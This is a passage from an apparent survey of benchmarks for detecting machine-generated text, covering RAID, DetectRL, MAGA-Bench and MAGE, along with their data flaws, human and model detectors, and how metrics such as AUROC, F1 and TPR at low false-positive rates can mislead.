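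Varying the settings revealed a weakness that a benchmark with one setting per model would miss. On RAID's news articles, at an FPR of 5%, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's text when the model always picked the most likely token, but only 0.1% of the text Mistral produced with random sampling and a repetition penalty. Dugan and colleagues note that no earlier public benchmark varied these settings, and that some were published without listing the settings used.

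RAID also withholds the labels for 10% of its data. Developers run their detectors on those passages and submit the scores, and the project computes the results for a public leaderboard. This prevents anyone from training on the withheld labels, but a detector can still train on the other 90%, which has the same domains and generators. The leaderboard lists such detectors separately, relying on developers to disclose that they trained on RAID. Detectors trained this way can score very high. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a competition where entrants could train on all of RAID's domains and models, several teams detected over 99% of the machine text at a false positive rate of 5%.

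Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argued in *DetectRL* that earlier test data was too clean. They collected 2,800 human texts, all from before ChatGPT, in each of four domains where misuse seemed likely (scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews). They generated the machine texts with GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. To imitate what people do with machine text, they asked models to write more like a person, translated the output into another language and back, and introduced misspellings and word substitutions. They altered human texts too, since people also make typing errors.

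Some DetectRL passages mix human and machine writing. In one group, human sentences replace a quarter of a machine text, and the passage keeps the label "machine" because a model wrote most of it. A multilingual successor, *DetectRL-X* (2026), has a separate category for human text that a model has polished, expanded or condensed.

The most deliberate attempt to make machine text harder to detect is from Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAGA-Bench*. It has 936,000 texts from 20 domains and 12 generators, in English and Chinese. They generated a plain version of the machine text and then an enhanced version for the same human documents, using four methods:

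- A standing instruction, drawn from a set of 80, gives the model a character and a style of speech.
- A separate model rewrites the prompt, adding detail that should lead to more human-like text.
- The generator trains against a detector and earns a reward when the detector takes its text for human.
- The generator criticizes its own draft and rewrites it once.

The reward method hardly worked at first because the generator and detector were trained on the same kind of data. Song and colleagues fixed this by computing each generator's reward with a detector trained on text from other domains and models.

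Across 12 detectors, the enhanced text lowered the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.63. Since the human documents stayed the same, the drop must come from how the models produced the text. The enhanced passages are also useful for training, since a RoBERTa detector trained on them averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on four outside datasets, compared with 0.83 for one trained on the plain text. It is less clear whether they resemble what people submit, because few students train a model against a detector.

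*MGTEVAL*, a 2026 platform, lets users build a benchmark instead of downloading a finished one. Li and colleagues designed it to take any collection of human text, prompt the generators the user selects, and store each passage with its label, source, language, model and settings. It can also apply 12 kinds of alteration, but only to the machine text. Their trial collection held 2,000 passages, and the results given earlier come from the 10% set aside for testing.

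| Benchmark | Year | Languages | Generators | Distinctive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 2023 | 2 | 1 | Human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions |
| MAGE | 2023 | 1 | 27 | Many domains and model families |
| M4GT-Bench | 2024 | 9 | 9 | Several languages, and finding where machine text begins |
| RAID | 2024 | 1 | 11 | Varied settings, altered copies, withheld labels |
| DetectRL | 2024 | 1 | 4 | Imitates how people prompt and edit |
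| MAGA-Bench | 2026 | 2 | 12 | Machine text made more human-like |
| MGTEVAL trial | 2026 | 1 | 1 | Users can build their own test set |

### Text that the models or detectors have already seen

*MAGE* acknowledges that its human sources may be in the training data of the generators it tests. A zero-shot detector may flag human passages that language models have memorized as machine-generated, as Binoculars did with the US Constitution. A generator asked to continue a memorized article may also reproduce part of the original, so that human-written text enters the benchmark labelled as machine text. Both effects would make detectors look worse than they are on new writing. *MAGE* did not measure either effect.

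It proposes collecting new online text that no model has trained on. But new online text may itself be machine-written, a problem that old sources avoid. I don't think any of these benchmarks resolves this trade-off.

Another kind of leakage gives detectors an unfair advantage. The 33 counterparts of the Taylor Swift article share a subject and, in most cases, an opening. If 26 of them are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, the detector is tested on passages closely related to ones it was trained on. *MAGE* describes its split as a division of texts and does not mention keeping related passages in the same set.

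Separate benchmarks can also overlap. MAGE and DetectRL both take human text from XSum, WritingPrompts and Yelp, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other has already seen three of the test domains. The survey by Gritsai and colleagues lists the same number of human texts, with identical average and median lengths, for Ghostbuster and MGTBench. These are almost certainly the same documents, so testing a detector on both would give no more evidence about false positives than testing it on one.

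Cleaning RAID's altered copies can cause a related problem by making them identical to other passages. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, cleaned RAID's training text by restoring look-alike letters and removing invisible characters and extra spaces. In a sample of 1,892 rows, 669 (35%) became exact duplicates of other rows. Deleting the duplicates, normally good practice, removed every example of three kinds of alteration. On RAID's hidden test, their detector caught 94.5% of machine text at an FPR of 1% when trained on the cleaned text and 96.6% when trained on the raw text. The test passages were cleaned in both cases.

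### Length and formatting

The median ChatGPT answer in HC3 is 1,012 characters long, against 422 for the median human answer, so a program could classify a fair share of them correctly just by counting characters. In *M4*, human texts are on average twice as long as machine texts, according to Gritsai and colleagues. A detector that learned from HC3 to label long passages as machine text would therefore tend to mislabel passages in *M4*.

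*MAGE* did not control length either, but its averages are closer, at 232 words for human passages and 280 for machine ones. An overall average can hide differences between generators. In RAID, human documents average 379 tokens, LLaMA's average 404, and GPT-3's average 186.

Dugan and colleagues deliberately did not control passage length, because they wanted the text that models produce without constraints. If ChatGPT really does give longer answers than people on a forum, length is useful evidence on that forum. But it isn't useful when a teacher sets a 500-word essay, and readers can't tell from a benchmark score how much of it came from length. DetectRL offers a practical solution, because Wu and colleagues cut passages into versions of different lengths and sampled 900 from every 20-word interval, which lets anyone compare results at each length.

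Formatting is easier to fix, at least in principle. *MAGE* removed line breaks, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy found detectors relying on in scientific documents. But this gives a detector trained on *MAGE* little chance to learn what the paragraphs in real essays look like. Chat models also leave traces of the conversation. Dugan and colleagues revised their prompts over several rounds to avoid comments about the task. DetectRL was less thorough. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that some of its machine passages, mostly from one generator, still begin with a chatbot's introduction, which makes them far too easy to detect because no human passage begins that way.

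### Unequal classes

In RAID's unaltered data, machine texts outnumber human ones by 34 to 1, so a detector that labels everything "machine" would be right 97% of the time. Dugan and colleagues avoid rewarding this by setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human text and then reporting the share of machine text it catches.

An unequal training set can also bias a detector toward one class. *MAGE* tested this by discarding machine passages at random until the training classes were equal. Its Longformer detector then recognized 85.4% of human text, up from 82.8%, but its recall on machine text fell from 98.3% to 93.0%, which lowered the average of the two by about a point. Even after balancing, the detector wrongly flagged more than one in seven human passages.

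That experiment covered only the overall balance, which varies much less than the balance within each domain. In *MAGE*'s training set, 61% of the Yelp reviews are human, but only 11% of the ROCStories passages are. A detector could learn to label restaurant reviews as human and short everyday stories as machine text, regardless of how they were written. This would lower its score on *MAGE*'s test sets, which are nearly balanced in every domain, and could also cause errors when the detector is put to use.

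### Wrong labels

Shill and Nandi report the most serious labeling error in these benchmarks. In one of DetectRL's ready-made evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 passages labeled human are machine text, as are 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. Both shares are 33.3%, which suggests a systematic mistake in assembling the files. Shill and Nandi traced the affected passages to DetectRL's original collection, where the labels are correct, and confirmed the mix-up by comparing three-character sequences. They found the error only in those two sets.

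A detector that separates human and machine text perfectly would appear to have an FPR of 33% on the faulty evaluation set, because it would correctly flag the 336 machine passages mislabelled as human. If those passages score like other machine text, its AUROC would be 0.83 instead of 1. Its TPR at 1% FPR would fall to about 3%, because the threshold would have to rise until the detector flagged only ten of the passages labelled human.

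DetectRL's published results don't show this pattern. The paper reports AUROCs above 0.97 for a RoBERTa detector in all four tests that use that measure. Either those tests used correctly labeled data, or the mislabeled passages shared some trait that the detector learned to associate with the "human" label. Anyone who trained or tested on the two faulty sets should still repeat that work.

In their survey of dataset quality, Gritsai and colleagues list *MAGE* as having 152,300 machine texts and 284,200 human ones, roughly the reverse of *MAGE*'s own counts. They also reverse the average lengths of the two classes. Datasets usually store the label as a 0 or a 1, and mixing up the two values would produce this result. If they made the same mistake in their experiments, their scores for zero-shot detectors on *MAGE* are wrong too.

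### Can a dataset's quality be measured?

Gritsai and colleagues tried to measure dataset quality directly, using samples of 1,000 documents from each of 18 datasets. In one test they replaced each word with a synonym with 70% probability, and in another they shuffled sentences. They then used a language model to convert the original and altered documents into lists of numbers, and measured the distance between them. They reasoned that in a good dataset, the changes should shift human and machine documents by similar amounts. On the synonym test, where 0 means equal shifts, HC3 scored 0.264 and *MAGE* 0.094. *MAGE* also had the second-lowest score on the shuffling test.

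A third measure uses intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the words of a text vary in when a model represents them as points in space. The formula is flawed because it measures the difference between the human and machine distributions in each direction, then subtracts one value from the other. Two bell curves of the same width give equal values in both directions, so they score 0 however far apart they are. The survey's figures suggest that this matters. In OUTFOX, a collection of student essays, human texts have an average dimension of 9.0 and machine texts 11.5, a gap of about two standard deviations, while in Ghostbuster both average 9.8. Yet OUTFOX gets the better (lower) score, 0.025 against 0.053.

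The survey concludes that every dataset fails at least one of its tests and that none allows a reliable evaluation of detectors. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the tests have no stated pass mark and count any difference between the human and machine passages as a defect. Some of those differences may exist because people and language models write differently, and a detector is supposed to find them. The line-break experiment described earlier is more convincing because it changed only a superficial feature.

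In the survey, a trained detector and two zero-shot methods all had F1 scores between 0.93 and 1 on HC3. On *MAGE*, the trained detector scored 0.84 and the zero-shot methods about 0.65, although the doubt about *MAGE*'s labels applies to these scores. HC3 is an easy test, so a high score on it alone is weak evidence that a detector works well.

### Generators that go out of date

Mady and colleagues trained their detector on four public benchmarks, HC3 Plus, M4, MAGE and RAID, and noted that all four use generators that were current in 2023. To add newer text, they had models including GPT-4o, Grok and LLaMA-3 write how-to articles. These articles and a set of machine-written peer reviews made up less than 3% of the 1.5 million training passages.

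The 2026 benchmarks use only slightly newer models. The *MGTEVAL* trial used a version of Qwen3-4B from July 2025. Song and colleagues tried to choose up-to-date models for MAGA-Bench, and they cite documentation for models including Gemma 3 and Mistral Medium 3, both from 2025.

Replacing the generators is the easy part of updating a benchmark. The human passages and prompts can stay the same, as they did when Song and colleagues produced several versions of their machine text, so any change in a detector's TPR comes from the new models. But someone has to pay for the new text and run every detector again. Until then, the leaderboard ranks detectors by how well they detect text from models that fewer and fewer people use.

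## MAGE's eight tests and detection on unfamiliar subjects and models

*MAGE* tests detectors in eight settings, which differ in the passages a detector trains on and the passages it must classify. In settings 1 to 4, the test passages are new but come from the same domains and generators as the training data. In settings 5 to 7, the generators, the domains or both are new to the detector. Setting 8 repeats setting 7 with every passage paraphrased.

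### How the settings grow harder

In setting 1, all the human text comes from one domain and all the machine text from one model, GPT-J-6B. For example, a detector might only have to distinguish restaurant reviews written by people from those written by GPT-J. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of the ten domains and averaged the results. Setting 2 combines the ten domains but takes the machine text from one model family at a time. Setting 3 uses one domain at a time, with machine text from all 27 models. Setting 4 combines all the domains and models and uses a single detector.

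Setting 5 leaves each of the seven model families out of the training data in turn and tests the detector on that family's text. This is stricter than leaving out a single model, because text from the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA is probably similar to text from the 13-billion-parameter version. Setting 6 does the same with each of the ten domains.

Setting 7 tests the detector trained on all of MAGE on both unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model. The human text consists of 200 passages from each of four new datasets: news from CNN and the Daily Mail, everyday dialogues, answers to biomedical questions, and film reviews from IMDb. GPT-4, then a new model, wrote the machine counterparts from prompts containing the highlights of a news article, the start of a dialogue, a biomedical question or the opening words of a review. Some of these domains are more familiar than others,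 since MAGE's training data already includes news, reviews of businesses and scientific abstracts.

### Results for four early detectors

The table gives average recall, with AUROC in brackets. Longformer, GLTR and DetectGPT are described above. FastText is a simple classifier that, in this test, used only pairs of adjacent words. All four detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

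| Setting | Longformer | FastText | GLTR | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One domain, one generator | 96.6% (0.99) | 94.5% (0.98) | 87.5% (0.94) | 86.4% (0.92) |
| 2. All domains, one model family | 96.1% (0.99) | 83.0% (0.89) | 77.6% (0.84) | 62.3% (0.60) |
| 3. One domain, all generators | 93.5% (0.99) | 81.7% (0.89) | 63.1% (0.80) | 60.5% (0.57) |
| 4. All domains, all generators | 90.5% (0.99) | 78.8% (0.83) | 55.4% (0.74) | 60.5% (0.57) |
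| 5. Unseen model family | 86.6% (0.95) | 68.6% (0.74) | 57.5% (0.65) | 62.3% (0.60) |
| 6. Unseen domain | 68.4% (0.93) | 63.5% (0.72) | 56.5% (0.72) | 60.5% (0.57) |
| 7. Unseen domains, GPT-4 | 75.8% (0.94) | 70.3% (0.74) | 57.7% (0.73) | not tested |

DetectGPT's performance dropped sharply between settings 1 and 2. In setting 1, it scored text with GPT-J-6B, the same model that wrote the machine text. In the later settings, its scoring model was rarely the one that wrote the text. DetectGPT has no training data to leave anything out of, so settings 3, 4 and 6 are the same test for it and its figures repeat. GLTR was already failing in setting 4, where it flagged 88% of the human passages as machine-generated.

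Only Longformer performed well on text from unseen generators. It did worst on text from OpenAI's models and the FLAN-T5 family. The hardest OpenAI texts to detect came from prompts that named a source to imitate, such as BBC News. *MAGE* suggests that the extra detail made the output more like human writing. A student's prompt that includes the full assignment is probably closer to these prompts than to the plainer ones.

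### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

In setting 6, Longformer ranked the passages well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it flagged 61.95% of the human passages as machine-generated, along with 98.75% of the machine ones. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the share flagged also depends on the threshold.

Suppose three human passages from a new domain score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, and three machine passages score 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The machine passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 may have worked well on the training domains, but here it flags all six passages. A threshold of 0.8 would flag all three machine passages and only one human passage.

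*MAGE* therefore adjusted only the thresholds of its ten detectors, using 0.1% of the training data from the left-out domains (four passages for the Reddit debate forum). The researchers then averaged the ten thresholds and applied the average to every domain.

| Setting and threshold | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, original | 61.95% | 98.75% | 68.40% |
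| 6, adjusted | 17.12% | 80.50% | 81.78% |
| 7, original | 47.50% | 99.14% | 75.82% |
| 7, adjusted | 11.22% | 84.12% | 86.54% |

The same adjustment added only one point in setting 5, from 86.61% to 87.62%, so unfamiliar generators evidently shifted the scores much less than unfamiliar domains did.

Adjusting the threshold raises the averages, but the detector now misses between 16% and 20% of the machine text instead of about 1%. It also still flags about one human passage in six in setting 6 and one in nine in setting 7, which is far too many for a teacher to act on. The left-out domains in setting 6 were no longer entirely unseen, since a few of their passages had helped to set the threshold. Setting 7 is more encouraging if, as *MAGE*'s description suggests, it used the same average threshold, because the adjustment then needed no labeled passages from the four new datasets.

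The abstract of *MAGE* in the 2024 conference proceedings says that the best detector can identify 84.12% of out-of-domain texts from a new model, while the preprint's abstract says 86.54%. Both figures come from setting 7 with the adjusted threshold. The 84.12% is MachineRec, the share of GPT-4's passages that the detector flagged, which is what both abstracts describe. The 86.54% is average recall, which also counts the human passages that the detector correctly left alone. It is probably a typing error for 86.45%, the mean of the recalls for human and machine text. Neither abstract mentions the human passages that the detector wrongly flagged.

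### Why mixing sources hides simple differences

Detectors have fewer obvious differences to learn from as a collection becomes more varied. *MAGE* used a language-analysis program to count named entities, parts of speech and phrase types in the human and machine text, then compared the counts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In setting 1, the differences were large enough that a detector could use dates and ordinal numbers as a shortcut. The differences shrank as the researchers mixed in more domains and generators, and they found no significant difference in setting 4. The average sentence length was also nearly the same, at 18.9 words for human text and 18.8 for machine text.

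Some of this convergence comes from averaging. The researchers ran a grammar-correction model over the passages and counted its edits. In forum posts, reviews and amateur stories, machine text needed no more corrections than human text, and sometimes fewer. In news, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts, human text needed fewer. Pooling the domains cancels out these opposite differences, though they remain within each domain. Simple counts had become useless as evidence of who wrote a text, but Longformer, which reads the whole passage, could still distinguish human from machine text, with an AUROC of 0.99 in setting 4.

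### People as detectors

*MAGE*'s annotators, whose average recall was only 54.5%, were linguistics students, and the paper does not report how much they had used language models.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often used language models for writing were much better at detecting machine-generated text than people who never did. They gave nine annotators the same 60 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the titles and subtitles of the human ones. The four annotators who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-generated. The five who often used them to write or edit flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and 3.3% of the human ones. Average recall, the measure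 used in *MAGE*, was about 52% for the first group and 95% for the second.

The inexperienced readers were also confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experts. They treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine and expected people to write more grammatically than models. The experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes and which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

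The five experts then read 240 more articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Some of the machine articles had been paraphrased or written to sound human. Over all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote made one error, missing a machine article. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, though with so few articles the true FPR could still be as high as about 2%.

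Individual experts were much less reliable than the vote. One caught only 17% of o1-pro's unaltered articles, after catching at least 87% in each of the earlier batches. Another flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. The sample was also small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the experts because their backgrounds resembled that of an early annotator who had done almost perfectly. The study therefore shows that some people can detect machine-generated text very well, but not how many can. Each expert cost $865, so a five-person vote came to about $14 an article, which is affordable for a disputed thesis but not for every essay in a course.

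### Results on MAGE in 2026

Scores on MAGE have improved over three years, though less on new domains than one would expect from the headline numbers. *MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training a detector. All five started from the same 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa and used the same data and method of choosing a threshold. The table shows average recall for four of them and for *MAGE*'s original Longformer.

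| Detector | Setting 4 (all seen) | Setting 5 (unseen models) | Setting 6 (unseen domains) | Human text flagged in setting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, from *MAGE* | 90.5% | 86.6% | 68.4% | 62% |
| Plain RoBERTa classifier | 90.8% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 63% |
| DeTeCtive | 94.8% | 91.7% | 76.7% | 44% |
| DSVDD | 94.4% | 90.7% | 79.1% | 37% |
| MD-ProTector | 95.1% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 39% |

The plain classifier nearly reproduces the 2023 result on unseen domains. The other methods do better by modeling the variety within each class. DeTeCtive compares a passage with its nearest neighbors in the training data. DSVDD learns a compact region for machine text and treats anything outside it as human. MD-ProTector learns eight reference points for each class and compares the passage with the closest human and machine points. All three still label more than a third of human passages from unseen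 domains as machine-generated. Their average recall in setting 6 is also lower than the 81.78% that Longformer reached in 2023 with an adjusted threshold, though that threshold was set using a few passages from the left-out domains.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average AUROC was 0.934, almost the same as Longformer's. But 99.4% of the detector's scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and only 69% of these extreme scores gave the correct classification. The detector gave 60.4% of the human passages a score of at least 0.95, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would help very little, and a useful threshold has to separate scores that are all very close to 1.

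The results also varied widely between domains. With a threshold that flagged 1% of the human text in the left-out domain, the detector caught 87% of the machine text on the Reddit debate forum but only 27% on XSum news. It averaged 59% across the left-out domains, compared with 80% when it had trained on every domain.

Shen and colleagues raised the average from 59% to 69% using ten human and ten machine passages from the new domain. They trained a small set of extra weights so that a few training steps on those 20 passages would adapt the detector. They then combined the adapted and original scores, giving the original more weight the further it was from 0.5. A simpler approach is a linear probe, which separates human and machine text with a flat boundary in a language model's internal representations. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient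 Detection of Machine-Generated Text* that such probes gained 11 points of AUROC on unfamiliar domains and needed fewer than 100 examples to come close to their best performance.

Detectors that score well on one benchmark often score poorly on another. Shen and colleagues found that their MAGE-trained detector caught 90% of ChatGPT's answers in HC3 at an FPR of 1%, but only 4% of the machine text in FAID, a collection of student theses and paper abstracts. Detectors trained on three other benchmarks had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.61 on MAGE. OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector scored higher, at 0.73, which the researchers attribute to GPT-2's similarity to some of MAGE's older generators. A modern detector's low score on MAGE may therefore partly reflect the age of the machine text.

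Mady and colleagues ran publicly available detectors from RAID's leaderboard on MAGE, keeping the threshold the same across test sets. ADAL catches 96% of RAID's machine text at an FPR of 5%, but its average recall on MAGE was 61%. TMR also catches 96% on RAID and reached 71% on MAGE. MELD scored high on both, with almost 100% on RAID and 96% on MAGE, which Mady and colleagues count as external data for it. Their own detector also reached 96% on MAGE, but its training data included MAGE, so that result corresponds to setting 4 rather than setting 6.

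### Changing the collection and the generator

*Detecting the Machine* offers a check on these findings with different data. The researchers trained detectors on HC3 and tested them on ELI5, where Mistral-7B had answered questions from a Reddit forum.

| Detector trained on HC3 | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 97% | 80% |
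| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 95% | 88% |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 89% | 57% |
| Classifier using 60 features of style | 1.000 | 0.863 | 99% | 73% |

DeBERTa's failure on ELI5 resembles Longformer's on MAGE. It gave human answers an average score of 0.85, so it labeled most of them as machine text. The style-based classifier made the opposite mistake. It gave human answers an average score of 0.07 and machine answers 0.50, so it missed many of the machine answers. A threshold carried over from one collection to another can therefore be too low or too high, and no one can tell which without labeled passages from the new collection.

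The paper attributes DeBERTa's result to the formal style of HC3. That explanation is doubtful, because 69% of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. DeBERTa was also only 78% accurate on ELI5 after training on it, while the four other encoders reached about 94% or more. The way the researchers trained this detector or prepared the two collections seems a more likely cause.

The researchers then had five open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, answer the same questions. On HC3's questions, the RoBERTa detector's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993, although it had trained only on ChatGPT's answers. On ELI5's questions, DeBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 whichever model had written the answers. These results support *MAGE*'s finding that a change of domain hurts detection more than a change of generator, although all five models are small and old by current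 standards.

Perplexity had an AUROC of roughly 0.9 on both collections. The style-based classifier easily beat it on familiar text but did worse on unfamiliar text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found a similar trade-off among trained classifiers. Those built from decision trees were the most accurate on familiar text, but linear ones performed more consistently on other text.

### Text from 2026 models

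The best commercial detectors handle ordinary prose from recent models well. Epoch AI, a research organization, collected blog posts, fiction and scientific writing from before ChatGPT's release and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages for comparison. According to The Decoder, three commercial detectors missed at most 0.7% of the machine text written without samples to imitate. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495, or 3.8%. Detection rates fell sharply when the models imitated an author's style from five writing samples.

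Language models have become strong detectors. In *MAGE*'s test, the 2023 version of ChatGPT caught only 12% of machine passages. *Frontier models need only one text* gave the same 860 documents to models from different years and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. On the kinds of document that Pangram 4.1 could also be scored on, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 were 98–99% accurate, and Pangram was 98% accurate. The models also flagged almost none of 9,687 English documents known to be written by people.

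*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of language models as detectors and found text from the newest generation the hardest to classify. Mean accuracy was 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B and 73% on text from Claude Opus 4.7.

The weakest results come from specialized writing by the newest models. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical text by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Pangram 4 labeled at most a quarter of the passages as AI or mixed. The study's own detectors also did clearly worse on these two models than on earlier ones. At a threshold that flagged only 0.005% of human passages, its text-based detector caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. Adding 1,150 passages from the two new models to the training data, about 1.5% of the total, raised this to 65%.

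## The measures computed from detection scores

Research papers seldom print a detector's scores for individual passages. They print one or two numbers computed from those scores, and a detector can look excellent on one number and poor on another. Ten passages are enough to show how this happens:

- Human passages score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60.
- Machine passages score 0.25, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

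### Measures at one threshold

The table shows the results at three thresholds.

| Measure | Question it answers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, or recall | What share of machine passages does the detector flag? | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| FPR | What share of human passages does it flag? | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Precision | What share of the flagged passages are machine text? | 71% | 80% | 100% |
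| F1 | Are precision and recall both high? | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts are right? | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average recall | How well does it do on the two classes, counted equally? | 80% | 80% | 80% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misclassifies one passage from each class, so every measure except the FPR is 80%. At 0.25, it flags all the machine text but also two of the five human passages, and F1 rises. At 0.65, it flags no human passages, and F1 falls. Of these three thresholds, the one with the highest F1 therefore flags the most human passages. F1 leaves out the true negatives, so correctly classifying human text does not directly raise it.

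Accuracy is the same in all three columns because it gives equal weight to missed machine passages and wrongly flagged human ones, though a teacher would probably consider one error worse than the other.

### When the mix of texts changes

The table compares the detector with a program that flags every text, using test sets with different shares of machine text. The detector's TPR stays at 80% and its FPR at 20%.

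| Machine share | F1, detector | F1, flagging everything | Accuracy, detector | Accuracy, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.18 | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 80% | 90% |

When 90% of the passages are machine text, the program that flags everything scores higher than the detector on both measures. *Glimpse* (2024), which proposes a zero-shot method, warns that accuracy works well only when the classes are the same size. Average recall avoids this problem because it stays at 80% for the detector and 50% for the program, whatever the share of machine text.

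A detector that flagged every passage as machine-generated would get an F1 of about 0.83 on *MAGE*'s training set and 0.985 on RAID's, because both contain far more machine text than human text. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) drew samples of 5,000 passages from *MAGE* and varied the share of machine text from 1% to 100%. F1 rose with that share for every detector, while AUROC and the TPR at a 1% FPR stayed roughly level. They think F1's dependence on the share of machine text partly explains the high F1 scores that developers have published.

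F1 can still mislead on a balanced test set. A cautious detector that catches 40% of machine text and never flags a human passage has an F1 of 0.57 on balanced data, below the 0.67 for flagging everything. Stowe and Patil found that flagging everything had a higher F1 than many real detectors on *MAGE*'s passages from unseen domains.

Precision also depends on the mix, as the earlier example of 1,000 essays showed.

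### Measures that cover every threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of machine text a detector catches, against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. In the ten-passage example, the detector catches 60% of the machine text with no false positives, 80% with one of the five human passages wrongly flagged, and 100% with two.

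AUROC is the area under this curve. Here the curve has a height of 0.6 over the first fifth of its width, 0.8 over the second fifth and 1 over the rest:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Five machine passages and five human ones make 25 pairs, and the machine passage scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, the machine passage scores 0.25 against 0.30, 0.25 against 0.60, and 0.55 against 0.60.

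Because only the order matters, AUROC can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as Fast-DetectGPT's standard deviations and a classifier's probabilities. But it requires scores, and *MAGE* also reports average recall partly because its human annotators and ChatGPT gave only yes-or-no verdicts. If a tie counts as half a win, a detector that gives only verdicts has an AUROC equal to its average recall. Reducing the example's scores to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 would lower the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80 without changing any verdict at that threshold.

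The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of machine text as it wrongly flags of human text. In the example, the EER is 20%, at a threshold of 0.5. Few users would want the two error rates to be equal, because even a detector with an EER of 5% would wrongly flag one in 20 human writers at the equal-error threshold.

Percentage improvements in AUROC can make small raw gains look large. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT improves on DetectGPT by about 75%, but they divide the gain by the largest gain possible. On text from five open models, AUROC rose from 0.9554 to 0.9887, a raw gain of 0.033 that they count as a 74.7% improvement.

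### Similar AUROCs, very different catches

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ROC curve, including false positive rates of 50% or 80% that would be unacceptable in practice. It can therefore rank the wrong detector higher for a task where false positives cause serious harm.

Two hypothetical detectors each score 100 human and 100 machine passages. Detector A scores two human passages above all the machine text and the other 98 below all of it. Detector B scores 90 machine passages above all the human text and the other ten below all of it.

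| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Equal error rate | 2% | 10% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 100% | 90% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0% | 90% |

A is better on the first three measures. At an FPR of 1%, however, it can flag only one human passage, so its threshold must be above the second-highest human score, and no machine passage scores that high. A is therefore the better choice for someone who can accept a 5% FPR, and B is better for someone who can accept only 1%.

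Real detectors differ in the same way. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) tested seven detectors on seven kinds of writing, from computer code to peer reviews. They left out any dataset that the detectors' developers had used for training or testing. For each kind of writing, they used 500 human texts, and the machine text came from GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The table shows the results for five of the detectors on peer reviews. One of them, LogRank, averages the logarithm of each token's rank.

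| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.94 | 75% |
| *MAGE*'s Longformer | 0.94 | 24% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.89 | 65% |
| LogRank | 0.89 | 49% |
| RADAR | 0.89 | 34% |

The gap was widest on the reviews by GPT-4o. Binoculars and Longformer both had an AUROC of 0.92, but at an FPR of 1% Binoculars caught 69% of these reviews and Longformer caught practically none. With 500 human texts, an FPR of 1% allows five wrong flags, so six human reviews with very high scores are enough to push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the GPT-4o reviews. Longformer's developers trained it on *MAGE*, which contains no peer reviews, and it often gives unfamiliar human text a high score.

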